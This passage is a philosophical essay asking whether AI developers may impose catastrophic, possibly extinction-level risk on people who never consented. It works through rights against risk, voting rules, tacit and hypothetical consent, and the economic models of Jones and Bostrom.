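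Giving people a right only against risks above some threshold does not solve the problem, because imposing a smaller risk can still wrong someone. Smith supposes a threshold of one in 500,000 and describes a man who picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The chance of killing the stranger is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet the man plainly wrongs the stranger.

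A threshold also gives odd results when many people share a risk. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between those two figures would rule out the pond and allow the river, although the chance of somebody downstream being harmed is about 63%.

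A rule based only on each individual's risk also fails to account for the expected number of people harmed. If a machine had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people at once, each person's risk would be the same as in the river case. But the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, whereas the river harms one person on average.

The other repair Holm considers is to let people infringe the right if they compensate those they endanger. But ordinary activity would again become impossible if drivers owed compensation to every pedestrian they passed. It is also impossible to compensate the dead. Smith mentions the further worry that a right cannot count for much if a wish for toast can justify infringing it.

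Holm concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. This is too pessimistic for catastrophic risks, because a risk can be clearly above the threshold even if nobody knows exactly where it lies, just as people can recognise a heap of sand without knowing how many grains make one. A 1% risk of extinction is 5,000 times Smith's illustrative threshold.

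Smith observes that most attempts to solve these puzzles have focused on the nature of rights. He looks instead at the nature of risk, which he proposes to measure by what would be normal as well as by probability. Roughly, if a toaster burns down a house, there must be a special explanation, such as a faulty wire, whereas the loaded revolver works as revolvers normally do when it fires. On this view, the wrong done by an AI developer depends partly on whether a disaster would need a special explanation. If developers had a well-understood method of keeping a superintelligent system under control, its escape would resemble the toaster fire. Without such a method, the project looks more like the revolver, even if the probability of disaster is low.

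### A system that benefits the person at risk

In his own solution, Hansson argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He works out what overrides it by improving a series of simpler rules.

Under mainstream risk analysis, a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them. Hansson tests this with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would face a 90% chance of death, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the manager releases the gas. Even so, Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman, because sending him might be unfair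 and infringe his rights.

A much stricter rule would allow a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who bears it. That protects the repairman, but it would also stop strangers from driving through your town, since their trips don't benefit you. *Risk Ethics* objects that such a rule lets minorities prevent social progress.

Hansson then brings in reciprocity. You may expose me to the dangers of your driving if I may expose you to the dangers of mine and we both benefit. The exchange can also be indirect. A factory near your home may pollute your air to make goods you never buy, while a distant factory pollutes somebody else's air to make the goods you do buy. So Hansson allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But such a system could give a sheltered upper class great benefits and leave workers in dangerous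 jobs only slightly better off than they would be outside society. He therefore adds fairness to his final rule, which says that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

This is a demanding test for frontier AI. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends asking who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. The head of an AI company does all three. A subsistence farmer in Malawi bears the same risk of extinction but decides nothing and may receive little. Cheap medicines or a share of the profits could make her position fairer, but they would not satisfy the rule if the risk to her life outweighed what she stood to gain. The balance could also differ within a family. A woman of eighty with an incurable disease might gain from a gamble on rapid progress, while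 her healthy granddaughter would lose by it.

Unlike a requirement of consent, the rule gives the farmer no veto if the system really does work to her advantage and treats her fairly, even if she sincerely objects. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it does not specify who should judge what is to her advantage. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel draws on Hansson's work in his account of new technologies as social experiments.

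### More power for those with more at stake

The philosopher Jukka Varelius thinks Hansson gives up on collective consent too quickly. He argues that a veto is sometimes appropriate even in group decisions, and that where it is not, a person's power over a decision should depend on what she has at stake. For example, he thinks a landowner has no right to block the use of land that means nothing to her if other people need it to survive.

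Suppose a threat to someone's life gives her 100 votes and a small convenience gives her one. Three people whom a new road would put in mortal danger would then outvote 200 people whom it would save a few minutes. Weighting votes this way avoids the stalemate Hansson feared, because people with trivial complaints could no longer stop a project.

Varelius's proposal works best when some people have much more at stake than others. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone's life, so everyone would have roughly the same weight. People who hope that AI will cure a fatal disease could also claim 100 votes on the other side. The scheme would then come close to one person, one vote, and people unwilling to accept the risk would again depend on how many others agreed with them.

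A different reply to Hansson would keep the veto but limit it to catastrophic risks, or to risks that are not reciprocal. This would answer the paralysis problem, since people could go on driving and making toast. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but a farmer does not expose an AI developer to any risk comparable to the one the developer imposes on her. A veto held by 8 billion people would amount to a ban on frontier AI development, but a ban on one activity is far from a society of stalemates.

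*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more workable version of the veto, held only by the major stakeholders. The paper discusses AI chips that would enforce rules on their own use, with several parties approving the rules. It suggests that requiring every major stakeholder's agreement could be justified when the consequences might be existential, even though any one of them might then be able to halt the whole industry. If ten governments each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, all ten would agree about 35% of the time. The paper predicts that major states would reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. A government's agreement also would not automatically count as the consent of each of its citizens, just as a tribal council's veto on a mine does not belong to each member.

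### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to decide how many people should have to agree to a group's decision. They imagined a person choosing a decision rule for her group without knowing which side she would be on in later votes. She would consider external costs, the harm she expects from other people's actions, and decision-making costs, the time and effort she spends reaching agreement.

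As the share of the group that must agree rises, external costs fall and decision-making costs increase. According to the book's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, a member can be free of external costs only if everyone must consent, because then she can block anything that would hurt her. If only decision-making costs mattered, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule, as Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

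The cost of reaching agreement rises steeply as a voting rule approaches unanimity, because each voter knows that the others cannot proceed without him. If a project promised a trillion dollars, each of 8 billion people could demand all of it in return for signing. Buchanan and Tullock say in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that bargaining costs in a large group might approach infinity. In their model, the best voting rule minimises the sum of these costs and the costs that other people's decisions impose on the individual.

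For example, let *s* be the share of the group that must agree. Suppose a person expects external costs of *E* × (1 − *s*), where *E* is the damage she expects if others can act without any agreement. Her decision-making costs are *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), which grow without limit as *s* approaches 1. Buchanan and Tullock describe only the general shape of the curves, so these formulas are illustrations. The table compares an ordinary project (*E* = 25) with a dangerous one (*E* = 10,000), with all costs in thousands of dollars per person.

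| Share who must agree | Decision-making costs | External costs, ordinary project | Total, ordinary project | External costs, dangerous project | Total, dangerous project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | **9** | 2,000 | 2,004 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.25 | 99.25 | 100 | **199** |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.025 | 999.025 | 10 | 1,009 |

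The best rule requires 80% agreement for the ordinary project and 99% for the dangerous one. In general, the total is lowest when 1 − *s*, the share of people the group may overrule, equals 1/√*E*, so damage a hundred times greater cuts that share to a tenth. If *E* were a million, 99.9% would have to agree, which would still allow the majority to overrule 8 million of the world's 8 billion people.

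Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that people will insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could severely harm them. Their example is a zoning board that may need near-consensus among the neighbouring owners to change a plot's permitted use. Majority voting is the usual way out of the stalemate this can cause, but they find nothing in their analysis that makes 51% special.

Their model also reflects poorly on how the world currently decides about AI risk. The most costly rule they consider lets any single member act in the name of the whole group. If any resident could order road repairs at public expense, each would get his own street mended while his neighbours paid most of the bill, and the town would spend far too much on roads. They argue that letting one commissioner decide everything would cost less. Frontier AI works in a similar way, since any company with enough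 money and skill can impose a risk on everyone while keeping much of the profit.

But the model cannot settle who should need whose agreement. A person who fears extinction will want near-unanimity before anyone may build a dangerous system. A developer can demand the same before anyone may stop it, on the grounds that a ban would severely damage its property rights. Both can cite Buchanan and Tullock, whose argument starts from rights the community has already defined. If Hansson is right that people have a prima facie right against exposure to risk, the developer is the one who needs agreement. The model also assumes that people choose the rule before they know their own positions, but the owners of AI companies already know theirs.

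### What a refusal costs other people

One objection to giving bystanders a veto is that if one person blocks advanced AI, everyone else has to do without its benefits, and they never agreed to that either. A cancer patient whom an AI-designed drug might have saved could complain that she is dying because someone else refused. Buchanan and Tullock recognise this kind of loss when they count the bargains people never make among the drawbacks of requiring unanimity.

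Part of the answer is that people generally have a stronger claim against others who would endanger them than against others who fail to help them. A man who needs a kidney may die if his cousin refuses to donate one, but the cousin does not need his permission to refuse. The cancer patient has a strong interest in the drug, but it doesn't follow that she may have it at the risk of her neighbour's life.

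The cousin, however, only withholds his own kidney, whereas a person who vetoes AI stops willing developers from serving willing customers. The veto restricts their freedom, so it needs a justification. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people have a right not to bear others' risks without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to do things that endanger others. He distinguishes risks that we could not generally prohibit without restricting freedom too much from risks that we could not generally permit without threatening well-being too much. The risk from making toast clearly belongs in the first group. It is hard to see how a serious chance of extinction could, so the developers' freedom alone does not defeat the veto.

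Another reply is that a refusal can be temporary. People who turn down an AI system this year can accept a safer one later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Some people would still die during the delay who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.0075 percentage points (600,000 ÷ 8 billion). Even if AI would prevent every death, the reduction would only have to exceed 0.75 percentage points. Hansson would warn against relying on such rough calculations, because the usual argument for using expected values assumes that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, which cannot happen after an extinction.

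The symmetry objection is strongest when refusing is also dangerous. Scott Aaronson, for example, argues that AI might save humanity from other threats. If one group would die without AI and another would die because of it, giving each person a veto would rule out both building it and not building it, although one of the two must happen. Rae (2014), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, first printed in 1975, argues on general grounds that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. For example, if Ann and Bob share an office with one thermostat, and Ann refuses any temperature above 20 degrees while Bob refuses any below 22, the room will still have some temperature, and at least one of them will not have agreed to it.

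No society can give everyone a veto over every outcome, because some people may refuse the risk of a new technology while others refuse to wait for it. But a developer who relies on this argument must show that waiting is dangerous enough for the second refusal to carry as much weight as the first. The prospect of a richer or more convenient life is not enough, because people who forgo it lose far less than people who die in a catastrophe.

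## Whether use, silence or past acceptance of risk counts as consent

No developer could get signed consent from everyone an AI catastrophe might kill. A defender of the developers could argue that people have already consented through their conduct, by using chatbots, raising no objection and benefiting from earlier inventions. Political philosophers have long debated a similar claim about governments, which also exercise power over millions of people who never signed anything.

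### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeper

The claim that people can consent without saying so goes back at least to Plato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, Socrates argued that by living in Athens for so long he had entered into an agreement with its laws. John Locke gave the idea its classic form in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that only a person's own consent can subject him to a government, so he had to explain how governments could bind people who had never stated their consent. He answered that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or merely travelling on the highway.

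Locke held that tacit consent obliges people only while they enjoy the benefit, so a landowner who sells his land may leave and join another commonwealth. A chatbot user who closes her account stops enjoying the product but remains exposed to the risk. Even if Locke was right about travellers, his theory would give a developer her permission only while she remained a customer, and the catastrophe might come later.

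In his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume attacked the argument that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He wrote that a person can consent by implication only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who could escape the captain's authority only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. People exposed to AI risk are in one respect worse off, because the man could leave the ship at the next port, while they cannot escape the risk by moving elsewhere.

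Hume accepted that people sometimes consent tacitly. His best example is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. The nearest equivalent in AI is perhaps an engineer who reads her future employer's warnings about extinction and takes the job anyway. Most of the people at risk have made no comparable choice.

### When silence means yes

The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, worked out when silence does express consent. He imagines a chairman who announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the change just as much as if they had shouted "aye", and they must turn up on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence this way:

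- The people concerned know that the situation calls for their consent.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do so.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If the chairman had told members to object by cutting off an arm, or by resigning and losing their benefits, their silence would not count as consent. But a member who kept quiet because the chairman made him nervous, or because he wanted a lift to the station, has still consented.

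Simmons allows that nearly any act can express consent where a suitable convention exists, so his conditions can also be used to judge whether conduct counts as consent. The table applies shortened versions of them to four supposed signs of consent to AI risk.

| Supposed sign of consent | Does she know that consent is in question? | Has she time and means to object? | Can she object at a bearable cost? |
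|---|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot | No, she wants a soup recipe | She can stop, but nobody treats that as an objection | Usually, unless her job depends on it |
| Accepting terms of service | Yes for the contract, no for a catastrophe | She can decline the contract but not the risk | Usually, unless her job depends on it |
| Not protesting | No, because nobody has asked her | There is no agreed procedure or deadline | That depends on where she lives |
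| Living in a society that builds AI | No | She can emigrate, which leaves the risk unchanged | Rarely |

### Using a chatbot

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That is about 15% of the world's 8 billion people, so even if every user had consented, 6.8 billion people would not have. Counting rival companies' customers would raise the share, though many of them also use OpenAI's products.

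Use is also weak evidence that the users themselves accept the risk. If one of them quit, OpenAI would lose less than a billionth of its users, and her own chance of dying in a catastrophe would stay the same, so she has reason to keep using the chatbot whether or not she accepts the risk. If all 1.2 billion stopped, development might well slow down, so users as a group may share some responsibility for the danger. But contributing to a danger is different from agreeing to bear it, just as a commuter whose exhaust adds to the smog hasn't agreed to breathe it.

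Ordinary chatbot use is not consent to catastrophic risk, even by the undemanding standards some philosophers set. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person need only understand that he is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what he is consenting to. If Daria proposes a kiss and Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, his yes is not consent at all. Likewise, a user who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe does not consent to a risk of extinction, even if the developer treats her request as acceptance of it.

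Enthusiasm for a technology doesn't count as consent to its risks either. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of Simmons's 1976 article, explains his distinction between consent as an attitude of approval and consent as an act. Someone who often praises AI may approve of running the risk without having given anyone permission to impose it on them.

Stephen Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, thinks critics of tacit consent demand too much. He once walked into a port terminal in Barbados past a sign stating that entry counted as consent to a search. He only wanted to get to the town, but he could hardly have complained if an officer had searched him. On his view, people can consent without intending to, and ignorance excuses them only if they could not reasonably have known better. Simmons similarly concedes that a diner who orders a meal without realising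 he must pay still owes the money if he should have known.

If Puryear is right, a developer might try to obtain its users' consent with a notice on the chatbot's opening screen, stating that the company's work could cause human extinction and that anyone who continued accepted this. Users would then know what they were accepting, but they still could not avoid the risk by declining. Suppose a man is going to fire a revolver at his neighbour whatever she answers, and he offers her $20 to say yes. She might as well take the money, but her agreement would not give him the right to shoot.

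### Accepting the terms of service

Clicking "I agree" to accept terms of service looks more like consent. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), writing about consent to the use of personal data in *Can AI be Consentful?*, deny that a click has moral weight by itself. Under EU data protection law, people's consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It must also cover each purpose for which their data is processed, and they must be able to withdraw it.

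A general chatbot contract would fail most of these tests of consent to catastrophic risk. It usually deals mainly with payment, permitted uses and liability. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks. She has not agreed to the use of a synthetic copy of her voice to endorse politicians. Likewise, a user who agrees to the rules for a writing assistant has not agreed to let its maker risk her life.

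Even an explicit consent clause might not be binding. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to let oneself be killed. People can validly accept a risk of death, as climbers and surgical patients do, but few would notice a clause accepting such a risk in a long contract.

### Not protesting, and staying put

Silence can count as consent if a government creates a clear way to refuse. Since 2015, Wales has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have registered a refusal. The government publicised the change beforehand, and refusing is easy and effective. Nobody has created anything similar for AI risk. People who object to the risk don't know whether to write to their member of parliament or to OpenAI, or whether they are already too late. In some countries they could go to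 prison for protesting, which would violate Simmons's last condition.

People also keep quiet because they have never heard of the risk, or because they think protest is useless. Hume describes a usurper who keeps such strict order for ten or twelve years that nobody even murmurs against him, though his subjects may still hate him. Opinion polls have faults, but they are better evidence of what people think than silence is, because pollsters ask people for their views.

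Puryear uses his examples to defend the old claim that adults consent to a state's lawful actions by staying within its borders. If he is right, Americans may have consented to their government's decision to let AI companies operate. But Americans are about 4% of the people at risk, and staying in Kenya is not consent to what American law allows.

Another of Puryear's examples helps explain why a company cannot rely on the argument. A host announces that any guest who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who meant to leave earlier but lost track of the time still owes the money. The host can set this condition because the house is his. He could not charge everyone still in the town at ten, and an AI developer has even less authority to set conditions for remaining on Earth.

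### Starr's accident records

A different way to infer consent is to look at the dangers people already live with. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to work out from accident records how much risk the public will accept. He assumed that the death rates a society had tolerated revealed its preferences, and that these preferences would last long enough to guide later decisions. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his main findings:

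- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- Acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous.
- People appear to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

These findings would not obviously help AI developers. If climbers accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death each year, Starr's ratio implies that the public would accept about one in a million a year from an imposed activity with the same benefit. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade comes to at least 1% a year, which is 10,000 times the risk the public would accept. Under the cube rule, AI would have to benefit people about 22 times as much as climbing does to make that acceptable. If acceptable risk rose only in proportion to benefit, it would have to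 benefit them 10,000 times as much.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which Starr's data were not enough to determine. Part of his evidence was that miners' wages rose with the danger of their work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, risk no longer rose with the cube of pay but roughly in proportion to the extra pay. Starr's figures for voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a cube. He had four data points for involuntary risks. One of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, and the other three suggested a sixth power. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so they could not differ by a constant factor of 1,000.

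The estimates of benefit were just as unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. Under the cube rule, a tenfold cut in the benefit reduces the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen concluded that simple mathematical laws of this kind probably do not exist, and noted that Starr had properly qualified his own results.

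### Danger money

Economists also infer the price of risk from the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs, an approach described in *Valuing Life*. Suppose a miner accepts an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000. At the same rate, a 1% chance of death would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people, several times what the world produces in a year. The rate is unlikely to hold at such high risks, since many people would not accept certain death for any sum.

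The miner also gets his $1,000 and can look for safer work. One premise of the Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* is that each person can reach any level of perceived injury risk by choosing among activities and goods. That may be roughly true of a worker with several job offers, but nobody can choose their own level of extinction risk.

Wong doubts that shoppers' values carry over to other choices, drawing on 1982 work by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. For example, a man on a tight budget may buy an old car without airbags and still vote for a law requiring airbags in every new one. Values also change over time, as Wong notes, so what people tolerated in 1969 is weak evidence of what they would tolerate now. Locke himself denied that a father's agreement could bind his children.

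Wong doubts that dangers can be compared on one scale. The comparison is especially hard for AI, because there have been no takeovers from which to calculate a death rate. He also warns that if experts can infer consent from statistics, they can decide for everyone else and report that the public has agreed. A surgeon who knew that his patient rode a motorcycle might infer that she would accept a risky operation, but he would still have to ask her.

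### Living on other people's inventions

The case for tacit consent is stronger when it rests on a whole way of life instead of a single purchase. Nobody asked each citizen before introducing electricity, cars or the internet, yet most people have kept the benefits and few would give them up. The benefits include safety. Econlib, an economics website, cites Peter Huber's claim that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. On this argument, people who have gained so much from inventions they were never asked about cannot fairly demand a veto over the next one.

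The argument that people who benefit from a technology should accept its risks is an argument about fairness. Socrates made a similar argument when he said he owed Athens his birth and education, and he kept it separate from his argument about agreement. People can owe something for benefits they never chose, but owing it does not show that they consented. Many of the benefits of technology are also impossible to give back, such as the immunity of a woman whose parents had her vaccinated as a baby.

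Fairness gives people some reason to accept ordinary risks from technology when they have benefited from technology that put others at similar risk. If a new translation program puts a man out of work, he may deserve help, but he can hardly complain that nobody asked his permission, because he has spent his life using machines that put other people out of work.

Past acceptance of risk carries much less weight as consent when everyone's life is at stake. Starr observed that society had found its acceptable balances "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". Thalidomide came off the market after it had injured thousands of babies, many countries banned asbestos, and governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. If people tacitly agreed to anything, they agreed to a practice in which the survivors of a disaster could stop whatever had caused it. Nobody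 could do that after human extinction, and after a permanent loss of control to AI, people might recognise the mistake but would be unable to correct it.

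## Whether it is enough that people would agree

A defender of AI development could concede that most people have never agreed to the risk, but claim that they would if asked. Almost everyone wants a longer and healthier life, so perhaps any reasonable person would accept some danger to get one. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, a term that covers two different claims.

When a patient arrives at hospital unconscious, doctors ask what that particular person would agree to, given their own beliefs, however unusual. A committed Jehovah's Witness would refuse a blood transfusion even to save his life. Political philosophers more often ask what idealised people, fully rational and well informed, would accept, and such people would presumably agree to the transfusion.

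In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their class, talents or religion. He thought they would guard against the worst position they might end up in. The economist John Harsanyi gave each chooser an equal chance of being anyone in the society, and concluded that they would maximise average welfare.

Harsanyi's choosers would accept a 5% chance of extinction if the average gain were large enough. It is less clear what Rawls's choosers would do, partly because he designed his thought experiment for a society's basic institutions, not single technologies. The worst-off person may be a child who dies in the catastrophe if AI goes wrong, or a child who dies of malaria if nobody builds it. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* says that none of these ideal situations has made risk easier to judge or the judgement less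 dependent on controversial values.

### A contract nobody made

In an essay on Rawls, reprinted in 1975, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its worth, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday because the owner would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, a developer can't impose a risk on a woman because she would have accepted it last year, before she had children.

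Dworkin also thought that imagined agreement adds nothing to an argument. In his example, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is winning and refuses. Telling the winner that he would have agreed before the game to throw in such a hand is only a way of saying that the rule is fair, which it would be even if nobody had imagined an agreement. Wong raises the same worry about geoengineering. If hypothetical consent gets its force from the values built into an imagined procedure, people can argue from those values directly. He also doubts that everyone could accept one procedure for a technology that might change what it means to be human, since people have incompatible views of a good life.

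If Dworkin is right, a developer who says that people would agree is offering a justification other than consent, probably that the benefits are worth the risk, and he has to defend that justification. He would not be disputing the premise that not everyone has consented.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls the claim that hypothetical consent cannot create obligations the "standard indictment". She argues that it does not apply to theories that use imagined agreement to find out which moral principles are justified. That seems right, since moral principles bind people whether or not they have agreed to them. She is more cautious about politics in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, where she grants that hypothetical consent may not oblige anyone to obey but argues that it can make political arrangements legitimate. If so, a government might legitimately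 license AI developers under rules everyone has reason to accept. That legitimacy would not by itself release a developer from his obligations to a person who objects.

David Enoch's reply in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) is more useful for individuals. He distinguishes two things people want from autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over their own affairs, and nonalienation, which is living in line with their own deepest commitments. If a stranger broke into your house and redecorated it exactly as you would have done, the result would suit your taste, but you would not have made the decision. An unconscious patient cannot decide, so the best his doctors can do is treat him in keeping with his commitments, which requires knowing what he would have wanted.

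This also answers the charge of redundancy, because the reasons that justify treatment are facts about this patient, not about what is good for people generally. But it supports only the personal kind of hypothetical consent. People who are awake can still decide for themselves, and a developer who acts on a guess about their wishes takes that decision from them even if the guess is correct.

A third idea, the philosopher David Estlund's normative consent, concerns what people ought to agree to. *Against Normative Consent* (2016) illustrates it with a stranger who needs your car to reach a doctor quickly. You may have a duty to say yes, and on Estlund's view a wrongful refusal does not count. *Normative consent and authority* considers the objection that a refusal can be wrongful only if someone gave you the chance to agree. Developers have not given people that chance. Even if they did,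 it is hard to see why a healthy person would act wrongly by declining a 5% risk of death for herself and her children, since accepting it would be a much greater sacrifice than lending a car.

### Objections nobody could reasonably make

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is based on what people could reasonably reject rather than what they would accept. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that, on this view, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody for personal reasons. The strongest individual objection prevails, and objections do not add up across people. It is therefore wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, since none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

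Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris. *Ex ante* contractualists discount each person's complaint by the low probability of injury, so they permit air travel. *Ex post* contractualists point out that about ten people will be injured, whoever they turn out to be, and give those people's complaints full weight. On that view air travel seems wrong, which most people find hard to believe.

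An extinction risk differs because either everyone dies or nobody does, so at a 5% risk the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is an expected outcome, and says that even *ex post* contractualists may discount unforeseeable harms. They could then be stricter about falling debris than about a 5% chance of killing everyone. Endörfer writes about routine activities with a low risk for each person, so he need not accept this result, but it suggests that the theory needs changes before anyone applies it to catastrophes.

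Discounting each person's complaint by the probability of the harm doesn't clearly protect healthy people. A woman with sixty years left would lose three years on average from a 5% risk of death. Suppose a man of thirty will die within a year unless AI produces a cure, which has a 30% chance of arriving in time and would give him fifty more years. A ban on AI would deprive him of fifteen years on average. His complaint is five times as strong as hers, and because different people's complaints are not added together, it would still be stronger if a billion people were in her position.

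Endörfer reports Rahul Kumar's point that people can also reject a principle because of the kind of conduct it permits, apart from its consequences. She could plausibly reject a rule that lets a company risk her life without asking her on that ground. Kumar also thinks that a principle permitting air travel should entitle anyone injured by flights to compensation, but nobody could claim compensation after human extinction.

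### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists estimate what people would accept by describing their preferences with a formula. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does this for AI. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year and carries an annual probability *δ* of ending the world. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

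*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American. He values a year of that person's life at about $250,000, and their annual consumption is about $40,000. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, the loss from another year of AI is 6% and the gain is 10%, so people should accept it. If *δ* is 2%, the loss is 12%, so they should switch the AI off at once. Jones made up both values of *δ* to illustrate the trade-off.

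How long people should go on depends on *γ* (gamma), the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of her next dollar if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so *v*(*c*) rises. With a 1% annual risk, they should stop when it reaches 10. If *γ* is 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches 33%. If *γ* is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

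Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. Either AI kills everyone immediately, or consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI) ÷ *U*(with AI)

where *U* is the total value of the future. For *γ* = 2, his formula gives the future without AI a value of 325 units and the future with AI about 342, so the gamble breaks even at a risk of 4.9%. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, and one that makes consumption infinite overnight. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

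| *γ* | Fast growth | Fast growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is above 1, even infinite wealth brings only limited satisfaction, so people with *γ* = 3 should refuse it at any risk above 2.6%. Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more, because it is the same kind of good as the one they are risking. Jones's results also depend on how much weight he gives the future. When he lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for *γ* = 3 and infinite consumption falls to 0.9% if AI doesn't change the death rate, and rises to 91% if AI halves it. If AI halves the death rate and *γ* = 1.01, the acceptable risk reaches 99%.

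Jones does not claim to settle whether to stop AI. He leaves out research that might make it safer, and he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10% of the population certainly dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the risk they accept. Even without these complications, the risk that people would accept in his model ranges from about 1% to 99%, depending on the assumptions, so the model cannot show what people would agree to without knowing which assumptions describe them.

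### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his case mainly on longer life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), everyone now alive will die within decades.

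His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to life, the limit on *x* would be 33%.

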